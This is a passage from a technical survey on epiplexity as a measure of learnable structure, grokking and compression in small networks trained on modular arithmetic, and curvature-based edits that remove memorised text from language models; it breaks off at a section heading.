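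A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that fast programs can hardly tell from coin flips. Let k be the length of the seed, n the length of the output, and ε(k) the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the two apart. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}} \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

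The proof uses any good predictor as a test to distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. Probabilities sum to 1, so a program can give a probability of $2^{-(n-t)}$ or more to at most $2^{n-t}$ strings, and a string of coin flips is among them with a chance of at most $2^{-t}$. For the generator's output, the chance is at most ε higher, since otherwise the program could be used to tell the two apart. Summing these chances over t from 1 to n limits the average saving, relative to n bits, to about $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits. The program that gives every string equal probability already achieves a total of n + c bits, so almost none of the total can be structure.

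The generator itself is short and produces exactly the right strings, but it can't serve as the best program because calculating the probability of a given string would require searching through the possible seeds, which takes far too long. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved this, but modern cryptography relies on it.

### Why storing one sample earns no credit

The definition needs the average over draws. For one fixed string of a million coin flips, a program that contains the string and a program that treats all strings as equally likely have almost the same total length. Without the average, the same million bits could count as structure or as noise.

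Storing one draw in the program does not reduce the average code length over new draws. The program needs a million bits to store the string, and the next draw will almost certainly be different. If the program puts half of its probability on the stored string, it saves bits on one string in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ and uses one extra bit on all the others. Information specific to one sample therefore counts as noise, which matches the distinction between learned structure and memorised data. Fresh random labels for the CIFAR-10 images have about 166,000 bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a network can store all of them in its weights.

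This also means that epiplexity describes a source and an observer, not a trained network. A network trained on a dataset with high epiplexity could still have mostly memorised it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly contrasts the available structure with what a learning process realises.

Arbitrary facts are harder to classify as structure or noise when they stay the same across datasets. Suppose a source produces questions and answers from a fixed phone book of 100,000 random seven-digit numbers, and every dataset covers the whole book many times. A program can store the book in about 2.3 million bits and then predict every answer. Those bits count as epiplexity, just as the museum's phone number counted as learned structure when other documents also gave it, so data can have high epiplexity without following any general rule.

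Taken literally, the definition doesn't settle whether the phone book counts as structure or noise. Another short program could start without the book, encode each number in 23 bits when it first appears, and copy it from then on. That moves the 2.3 million bits into the noise part but changes the total by only the length of a few instructions. Sophistication is unstable in a similar way. In practice, the estimates below encode the data with a network whose weights no longer change, so they would count the book as structure.

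Theory also gives only a weak guarantee of how large epiplexity can be. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. For a billion bits of data, $\log_2 n$ is only about 30. The bound is weak because the proof must rule out every program of up to s bits, which multiplies an adversary's chance of success by about $2^s$. The assumption makes the chance before this multiplication smaller than any inverse polynomial, which is enough only for s of about log n. The far larger values measured on real data therefore rely on the failure to find shorter programs, not on a proof that none exist.

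### Two ways to estimate it

Since nobody can search all programs, Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks. A network with N parameters needs about 6ND operations to train on D tokens and about 2NM to encode a dataset of M tokens. For each compute budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

The simpler estimate of the program's length is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area equals the prequential code length minus the code length of the same data under the final network. It is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls at once and levels off. It is large when the loss falls steadily for a long time. In most of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues calculate the code length under the final network from the final loss on unseen data, which makes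 the estimate the same as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues. The estimate therefore also depends on how efficiently the network trains.

The second method, the requential code of Qiu and colleagues, sums the divergence between a teacher and a student during training. Finzi and colleagues show that the area approximates a requential code with a fixed teacher that already matches the source. With that teacher, the sum includes the student's full divergence from the source at every step. A teacher that stays only slightly ahead of the student gives a smaller sum, which is why the area is usually several times larger than the requential code. The two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, but the requential code takes 2 to 10 times as long to calculate.

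Neither method gives a guaranteed upper or lower bound on epiplexity, because a program that shortens the total description further could be longer or shorter than the one already found.

### How structure depends on the observer

Running a fixed program on data can hardly increase its Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, but it can increase epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from the old values of that cell and its two neighbours. They gave transformers a row of 64 cells and had them predict its state 48 steps later.

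With rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30 the models made no progress, so all of the output counted as noise. With rule 54 the loss kept falling as compute increased, and epiplexity was high. Each rule takes eight bits to write down, and all three need the same computation to run.

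In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues found that an observer with more computing power can see less structure in the same data. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that first wrote out the row after every fourth step. At low compute, the direct method gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose with compute. They think these networks were learning the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when those patterns collide. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step method gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had found the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data, where a short exact program is usually unattainable.

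Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that an observer who has a market simulator's code may find almost no epiplexity in the simulated price paths, even though someone who sees only the paths has much to learn from them.

A predictor may also need more structure than the program that generated the data. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 to 32 random cells for four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the best possible. To reach that loss, the network had to infer the hidden cells as the output appeared, which the generating program never does. The compute required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the measured epiplexity also grew.

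The order of the data also affects how much a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of up to 160 million parameters on chess games written in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but predicting the moves from the board requires inferring how the game reached that position. With large compute budgets, the board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy, meaning the networks predicted it less well, and higher epiplexity, meaning they learned more from it. With small budgets, the difference disappeared.

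### Text, images and transfer to new tasks

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity can explain why some training data are more useful for new tasks. They applied the requential code to five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images had the most total information. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels.

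For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. For a very large network trained on D tokens, the loss is about $E + (D_0/D)^\beta$, where E, $D_0$ and β depend on the kind of data. The area above the final loss then gives the epiplexity of a dataset of M tokens:

$$S \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, M^{1-\beta}$$

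With their constants, and after conversion to bits, a trillion tokens give these values:

| Data | Epiplexity, billions of bits |
|---|---|
| Text | 90 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 |
| Images, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 |
| Video, as learned codes | 7.5 |

Even for text, epiplexity is only about 3 percent of the total. The rows are only roughly comparable, because a token represents a different amount of material in each and the area method tends to give high values. The two image rows also show how much the result depends on how the data are represented.

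More structure helps with a new task only if the task needs that structure, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a particular task. They fine-tuned the two kinds of chess network on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks. The board-first network did about as well as the other on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. They attribute this advantage to a richer understanding of the board, but a simpler explanation for part of it may be that the format was familiar. The judging task gave the network a board and asked for an answer, which is how the board-first training data were arranged, while the puzzles were written as sequences of moves.

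In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the link between epiplexity and transfer, which they called largely untested. They trained a separate network with 124 million parameters on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.01 for the size of the network's weights. With only five data points, the 0.88 correlation is suggestive at best (p = 0.05). The parts also differ in many other ways, such as how closely they resemble the benchmarks.

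*PRECOCIAL* (2026) pretrains small networks on synthetic data generated by programs. Networks pretrained on data with more epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The final loss on the synthetic data had almost no correlation with perplexity on Wikipedia (−0.08). But epiplexity was a poor guide to small improvements. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an earlier program's data had more epiplexity than the final program's, although the final program led to better predictions.

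A stronger test is to select training data by epiplexity and see whether the network improves. As *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither estimator gives a signal for each training batch with little compute, so Su and colleagues used an approximation. They predicted how the loss on each data source would fall and sampled more from the sources with the largest predicted gain in epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3 percent accuracy on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.8 percent for ADO, an earlier selection method, and 42.2 percent without selection. With 124 million parameters, the method was practically level with ADO (39.5 against 39.4 percent). The gains are small, and nobody has proved how the approximation relates to true epiplexity.

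Su and colleagues also trained a text generator with a reward for raising the epiplexity of another network's training data. This reward avoided two failures of simpler rewards. A generator rewarded for predictable text became repetitive, with 47 percent of its four-token sequences repeated, compared with 0.7 percent under the epiplexity reward. A reward based only on the latest batch pushed the text towards noise. The benefit for new tasks was less clear. Networks trained on the epiplexity-guided text averaged 76.7 on a set of language tasks, compared with 76.0 for networks trained on text from a generator that had not been trained with a reward. Su and colleagues consider the differences small compared with the variation between runs.

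## Whether compression causes generalisation: experiments on small networks

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. Many networks that predict new data well also have contracted representations or short descriptions, but we can't tell from this whether compression made them generalise. To test this, researchers need a task on which they can see when a network stops relying on memorised data and can force it to compress. They usually choose arithmetic with remainders. Small networks trained on it often show *grokking*, which means they fit their training data early and generalise only much later.

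### What the networks learn

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set contained a random 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. It rose to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

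Early in training, the network works like a lookup table. Storing the labels of about 3,830 training pairs without any rule takes about 26,000 bits, which a network with roughly 226,000 weights can easily hold.

The late network uses an algorithm that turns addition into rotation. It places each number n on a circle, at an angle of $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn. Adding 50/113 of a turn gives 150/113, which ends at the same point as 37/113, and 37 is the correct answer. The network does this in steps:

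1. The embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using identities such as
$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
3. For each possible answer c, which has the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output layer calculates
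$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 for the correct answer, but with a single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the cosines add up to 5 for the correct answer and about 2.6 for the highest-scoring wrong one.

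When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of these cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which the training settings determined whether a network solved the same task with this circuit, called the "clock", or with a variant called the "pizza".

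Because the algorithm is known, researchers can track the two solutions separately. The loss with only the key frequencies kept measures how well the rotation algorithm works by itself, and the loss with those frequencies removed measures how much the network can do by memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found three phases. The network first memorised its training data. The rotation algorithm then grew gradually in the weights, with little visible effect on test accuracy. Finally, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) removed the memorised part, and test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as noise that hampers the general algorithm until it is removed.

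On this account, discarding memorised data improves predictions, but only because the network has already learned the rule. The task is a clean test for this reason and because researchers can check every unseen pair instead of estimating accuracy from a sample. Its main limitation is that the unseen pairs come from the same small table as the training pairs.

### Measures that fall at the transition

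A popular explanation of grokking is that training favours more efficient solutions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that a network contains a memorising circuit, which it learns quickly, and a generalising circuit, which it learns slowly. The generalising circuit produces equally confident outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Consistent with this explanation, several measures of complexity fall at around the time the network begins to generalise.

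DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how many bits a network's weights take after compression. Compressing the raw weights gives a poor estimate, because they contain a lot of random detail left over from the starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first look for simpler weights $\hat\theta$ that barely change the training loss:

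$$|L_S(\theta) - L_S(\hat\theta)| < \epsilon$$

They then compress these with ordinary software, which gives a result 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler approaches do. In networks trained with regularisation (an added pressure towards simpler weights), the compressed length rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks never generalised.

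The *linear mapping number*, introduced in *Grokking as Compression* (2023), estimates how many different linear functions a network uses across its inputs. It is computed from a table that scores how linearly related each pair of inputs is, from 0 to 1, and equals 2 to the power of the entropy of the table's normalised eigenvalues. It is 1 if every pair scores 1, and 100 for 100 inputs that are all unrelated. This number also falls around the transition.

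A third measure, *effective rank*, describes a single weight matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, $\sigma_i$. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{1}{p_i}\right)$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, whereas values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9.

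de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, proposed adding mutual information to this list. They trained two-layer transformers on modular division and on combining permutations of five objects, and estimated $I(X;Z)$ by sorting unit activity into bins. On division, training error vanished after about 5,000 steps and test accuracy peaked after about 100,000. The estimate rose until roughly the end of the fitting phase and then fell while the network generalised. They suggest that $I(X;Z)$ can serve as a *progress measure*, a quantity that shows how far learning has come before accuracy does.

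The earlier objections to binned estimates apply here too, so the fall was probably in how widely the activity spread over the bins. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also did not report the same measurement for a network that memorised its data and never generalised, so it is unclear whether the fall is specific to generalisation. They present their two-phase account only as a plausible interpretation.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger causal claim in *Grokking*, arguing that simplification inside the network drives the transition to generalisation. They trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and found that an estimate of the weights' algorithmic complexity fell sharply as the network began to generalise. By the end of training, bypassing the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy. These results show that the network became simpler, but they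 could look the same if simplification followed generalisation or merely accompanied it.

The comparison by DeMoss and colleagues is closer to a causal test, since they changed the regularisation and both complexity and generalisation changed with it. But regularisation changes many things about training at once, so a more direct test is to change the complexity itself.

### When the rank falls

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied both the timing and the effect of lower rank. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from 30 random starting points, using 30 percent of the pairs. All the networks had memorised the training set by step 250. Mehendale and Chopra define the onset of generalisation as the first step with 95 percent test accuracy. One network never reached that accuracy, and the others reached it between steps 6,500 and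 21,000.

This wide range makes it possible to tell whether compression follows memorisation or generalisation. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the feed-forward layer fell most steeply about 900 steps after generalisation began, however late that was, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. If memorisation had set off the compression, the rank should have fallen at about the same step in every network.

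Mehendale and Chopra measured the fall in effective rank only from step 4,000, to exclude an earlier fall unrelated to learning. Weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the original random values had shrunk to 2 percent of their size. Because random values are spread over all directions, losing them reduced the effective rank to about 60 percent of its initial value, whether or not the network later generalised. After step 4,000, the effective rank fell by about 60 percent in the networks that generalised and by 15 to 23 percent in seven that only memorised.

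Six of those seven networks were trained with weaker weight decay, which also affects rank, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that generalised, and its effective rank fell by only 15 percent. A comparison at the same training step also supports the finding. At step 10,000, networks that had already generalised needed about 43 directions to account for 99 percent of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. Networks that generalised later needed 77, and the one that never generalised needed 84.

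In most of the networks, compression started after test accuracy had begun to rise but before it was high. The late fall in effective rank began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34 percent, and about 37 percent of the fall had happened by the time accuracy reached 95 percent. This order makes it unlikely that the falling rank set off the transition, but it may have helped to complete it.

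### Counting the directions a network needs

Effective rank describes the weights, not how much the network relies on each direction. A more direct way to measure that reliance is to delete the weakest directions of a matrix one at a time and count how many can be removed before test accuracy drops. Mehendale and Chopra show that this count can be badly misleading.

Accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.60 and the best wrong answer 0.50. If deleting a direction lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the prediction changes. If the best wrong answer scores only 0.13, the same changes leave the prediction correct. So as the margin between the two scores grows, one can delete more directions without losing accuracy, even if the outputs depend on those directions as much as before.

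This happened in their second type of network, which had a single hidden layer and no attention. Between generalising and step 20,000, its typical margin grew more than fourfold. Over the same period, the number of directions it needed to keep 99 percent of its test accuracy fell from about 110 of 128 to 65, an apparently strong compression. The number needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10 percent of their original values did not fall. It was about 122 both before the network generalised and at step 20,000, and 127 at the end of training. A network trained on random labels needed 123.

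Before the transition, the transformer needed between 27 and 53 directions, depending on the matrix, to keep its outputs within 10 percent. Afterwards it needed only about 8 to 13. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing *subspace crystallization*. The final number fits the embedding, which used about four frequencies, each taking two directions (a sine and a cosine). The network without attention solved the same task by spreading its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, so a network can learn a correct rule without confining it to a few directions.

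The output count also differs in its timing. For three of the four matrices, it had completed half its fall about 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 60 percent. The memorised part disappeared at the same time, about 900 steps after the rotation algorithm was half formed. Whether compression comes before or after the 95 percent mark therefore depends on which kind of compression one measures, and timing alone cannot show whether compression causes generalisation.

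### Forcing the rank down early

If low rank causes generalisation, a network that has low rank from the start should generalise sooner. To test this, Mehendale and Chopra replaced a weight matrix W with a product of two smaller ones,

$$W = AB$$

where A has r columns and B has r rows. W then cannot have a rank above r, no matter how training changes A and B.

Writing a matrix as a product also changes how the network trains, even if r is large enough to allow full rank. In the network without attention, this change alone brought generalisation forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. In the transformer, the same change to the feed-forward layer's input matrix delayed generalisation from step 10,500 to step 14,100. The right comparison for a capped network is therefore a *factorised control*, which has the same product form but no effective limit on rank.

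The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. With its rank capped at 32, the network without attention generalised at about step 4,100. That was a third as many steps as the ordinary network took, but two and a half times as many as the factorised control. Without the factorised control, this result would have looked like good evidence that low rank speeds up generalisation.

For the transformer, they trained five networks at each cap for 25,000 steps. The onset is the average over the networks that generalised.

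| Highest rank allowed | Feed-forward input: generalised | Onset (step) | Embedding: generalised | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The finished transformers needed only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the embedding, so caps of 16 and above left room for the solution. None of the caps clearly sped up generalisation, and capping the embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. Some of the averages are lower than the control's, but they leave out every network that failed to generalise within 25,000 steps, which makes the capped networks look faster than they are. The details are also noisy, with only five networks per cap. For instance, the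 embedding did worse with a cap of 32 than with one of 24, for no obvious reason.

A gentler method gave a similar result. In the network without attention, a penalty on the sum of the singular values lowered the effective rank from about 116 to 79 by step 11,500. The network then generalised at step 16,200 instead of 12,700. Stronger penalties prevented it from learning.

These experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that low rank makes a network generalise, but they don't rule out a benefit from pressure towards simpler solutions. A network may need spare directions while it is learning a rule, even if the finished rule uses only a few. If so, capping the rank from the first training step would interfere with learning. Weight decay, by contrast, leaves all directions available and removes the ones that contribute little. Researchers could test this idea by imposing the cap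 only after the rotation algorithm had begun to form.

The network without attention also shows that compression isn't always necessary for generalisation. Raising the weight decay from zero to 0.1 hardly affected when the network generalised, but reduced the later fall in effective rank from 15 percent to 0.5 percent. At 0.1, it reached 100 percent test accuracy with an effective rank slightly above that of its random starting weights. Mehendale and Chopra traced the late fall in this network mostly to the optimiser's effective learning rate, so someone who saw only the fall in rank could mistake a side effect of the optimiser for evidence that the network had learned a rule.

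*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes more task-specific constraints. One limits the geometry of the network's internal vectors, and the other forces the network to combine the two numbers in a way that ignores their order. The paper hypothesises that removing freedom the network could use to memorise will let it skip the long memorisation phase. These constraints build part of the answer into the network, so a success would be better evidence for choosing the right restriction than for compression in general.

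### What determines how long the delay lasts

Small transformers often generalise without memorising first and compressing afterwards, so generalisation doesn't require that sequence. Song and Ye's networks could generalise immediately despite having room to memorise, which they explain by comparing how quickly a network learns a rule with how quickly it memorises. For each model size, they measured how long a model took to learn modular division and how long a model of the same size took to memorise random labels with the same number of bits. Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the data, so generalisation wasn't delayed. As models grew, both times fell, but the time to memorise fell faster. Delayed generalisation, or grokking, began at around the size where the two times were equal.

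How long memorisation took depended mainly on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the labels would fill. Song and Ye fitted the number of passes through the data as

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f}$$

A model that needs 10 percent of its capacity would take about 37 passes, and one that needs 50 percent would take about 3,100. Across ten prime moduli, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, but was typically about 48 percent too high. The same laws predicted that consistent grokking would disappear for primes above about 168. Song and Ye still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

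The amount of training data also has a large effect. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, of which 297 generalised after fitting their data. The time until they generalised roughly followed

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where H is the width of the network, D the fraction of all pairs in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training fraction made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast. Song and Ye found a much stronger effect of size, with the time to generalise falling by about half when the number of parameters doubled. They used a different architecture and included far smaller models, so the two results may not conflict.

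Kataria also found that nearly all networks generalised with a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60 percent at 0.1. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. But de Mello Koch and Ghosh's transformers and Mehendale and Chopra's attention-free network generalised without any weight decay, so regularisation is not always required.

Among the runs that Kataria examined in detail, 14 had a substantial delay between memorisation and generalisation. In all 14, the overall size of the weights, another measure of compression, shrank during the delay, typically to 42 percent of its earlier value. This is consistent with the finding that rank falls late, because halving every weight leaves a matrix's effective rank unchanged. The shrinkage may not be specific to networks that generalise, since weight decay shrinks the weights of any network whose training loss is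 already close to zero, and Kataria did not report the same measurement for networks that never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues point out that weight decay alone does not guarantee a short description, because a network can keep storing detail in the finer digits of small weights.

### A recurrent network that needed a bottleneck

In one experiment, a narrow layer did seem to be essential for generalisation. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of a system that changes over time. Each system had three variables. One was the Lorenz system, a well-known example of chaos. They used a random rotation to place the three variables in a ten-dimensional space, and added noise. They trained the network on three systems under many different rotations, then tested it on new rotations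 of those systems and on three systems it had never seen.

The inputs went into 500 recurrent units with fixed connections. A trainable *bottleneck* layer summarised the state of these units in a few numbers, which a linear readout used to make a prediction. The network did well on new rotations and new systems when it had the bottleneck, but without it, the network fitted its training data and failed on both. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalisation.

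However, their results do not show that the layer has to be narrow. The error fell as they widened the bottleneck, was lowest at ten units, and rose only slightly beyond that. Ten is the dimension of the inputs, while the underlying systems have three variables. Fewer units do worse because the readout is linear. With k units, its predictions all lie in a k-dimensional part of the ten-dimensional space, whereas the different rotations spread the systems across all ten dimensions.

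A bottleneck of ten units also doesn't restrict what the network can compute. With $Y_t$ for the state of the 500 units, the prediction is

$$\hat X_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}} W_z Y_t$$

where $W_z$ is the bottleneck and $W_{\text{out}}$ the readout. Without the bottleneck, a single matrix with 10 rows and 500 columns does the same job. Such a matrix has a rank of at most 10, so one can always write it as a product that passes through ten units. Every prediction rule that is available with the ten-unit bottleneck is therefore also available without it.

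The difference in results must then come from training. Rajpal and Goodman trained the bottleneck by gradient descent on many rotations and fitted the readout by ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. As they describe the set-up, removing the bottleneck leaves only the regression, so it also removes the gradient descent. Mehendale and Chopra's factorised control solves the same problem. A rank cap of r written as W = AB is a linear bottleneck with r units, and in one of their networks adding such a layer at full width made generalisation more than seven times as fast. The recurrent study's closest equivalent to a full-width control is its bottlenecks with more than ten units, which did almost as well as the best one.

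Rajpal and Goodman also tracked an information bottleneck loss, which rose early in training and then fell. They compare this with grokking, although their networks' prediction error fell steadily, without a long delay. The loss includes the information that three summary variables carry about the 500 units. Because those variables are an exact function of the units, the measured information depends on details such as rounding, as it does in other networks without noise.

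Even so, the study tests a kind of generalisation that modular addition cannot. A network that adds numbers modulo 97 only has to fill in the rest of a table, and details specific to its training pairs do no harm unless they affect its answers to other pairs. But a network given a new rotation or a new system can fail because it relies on something that was true of every training example. The recurrent network's final representations did use close to three dimensions, the same number as the systems themselves, even when the layer had room for more. Discarding information might matter more when the rotation or system is new, but showing this would take a comparison between narrow and wide layers trained in the same way, with a much larger difference between them than Rajpal and Goodman found.

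## What survives when weights are removed, perturbed or retrained

The experiments on small networks limited what a network could store while it was learning. Another approach is to test, after training, which of the things a network has learned are durable. There are three kinds of durability, tested by damaging the weights, training the network further on other data, and comparing networks trained on separate samples from the same source. If durability were a reliable sign of learned structure, structure would pass all three tests and memorised data would fail them.

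### Removing the weights that few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues decide which parts of a network to remove by measuring *loss curvature*, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so moving the weights a distance t in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, t^2$$

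Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to lose the memorised answer. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out that averaging over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Along a direction in weight space that all of them depend on, each has curvature 1, so the average is 1. Along a direction that only one memorised example depends on, that example has curvature 100 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.1. Removing the second direction ruins one answer and hardly changes the average loss.

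Calculating all the curvatures directly is infeasible. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its table of second derivatives has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables of a million entries each. Let a be the activity entering the matrix for one token and g the gradient of the loss at its output. K-FAC treats the two as independent and approximates the curvature by

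$$\mathbb{E}[g g^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of the first table with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, the curvature along the combined direction $u_i v_j^\top$ is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. A direction therefore scores highly if its input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to its output.

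Any weight matrix is a weighted sum of these combined directions. Merullo and colleagues edited feed-forward matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo2 7B, keeping the directions with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60 percent of the total and setting the rest to zero. Given a 64-token prompt, the model recited the next 48 tokens exactly for 99.9 percent of a set of memorised passages before the edit and 3.4 percent after it. On famous historical quotations, which played no part in tuning the edit, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. With a method trained to suppress specific memorised passages, the model still recited 60 percent of the quotations.

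The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature may not be essential to the result. Removing the smallest singular values instead, which requires no data, left 17.5 percent of the quotations and gave a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter model, where it left 28 percent of the quotations, compared with 40 percent for removing singular values.

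An image version of the experiment is easier to interpret because the researchers knew exactly which labels the network had to memorise. They trained an image classifier with random labels on 10 percent of its training images. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5 percent of the random labels, down from 81.6 percent. It gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those images, up from 10.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The network had learned enough structure to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden that structure.

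### Which abilities survive the edit

The edited language model lost more than its memorised passages:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93 to 99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3 to 16% |

The loss in mathematics seems to come mainly from errors in calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent on evaluating expressions such as "not True and False". Its accuracy on facts changed little for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for the heads of companies.

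Methods of addition count as learned structure, and so do facts about the world if other documents from the source also give them. The edit separates directions that many tokens in the sample use from those that few use, so it doesn't separate structure from memorised data. Measuring curvature on text with far more arithmetic would presumably protect arithmetic better.

Studies of *pruning*, which deletes weights or larger parts of a network, found a similar order of losses. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that removing more than 30 percent of a model's weights significantly harmed its recall of facts from training, but the model largely kept its ability to use information in the prompt even after losing 60 to 70 percent. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning image classifiers barely changes overall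 accuracy and mostly harms predictions for rare and difficult images. Rare images can still follow a genuine regularity, so pruning can also damage structure that few examples use.

### Memorised text under pruning and rounding

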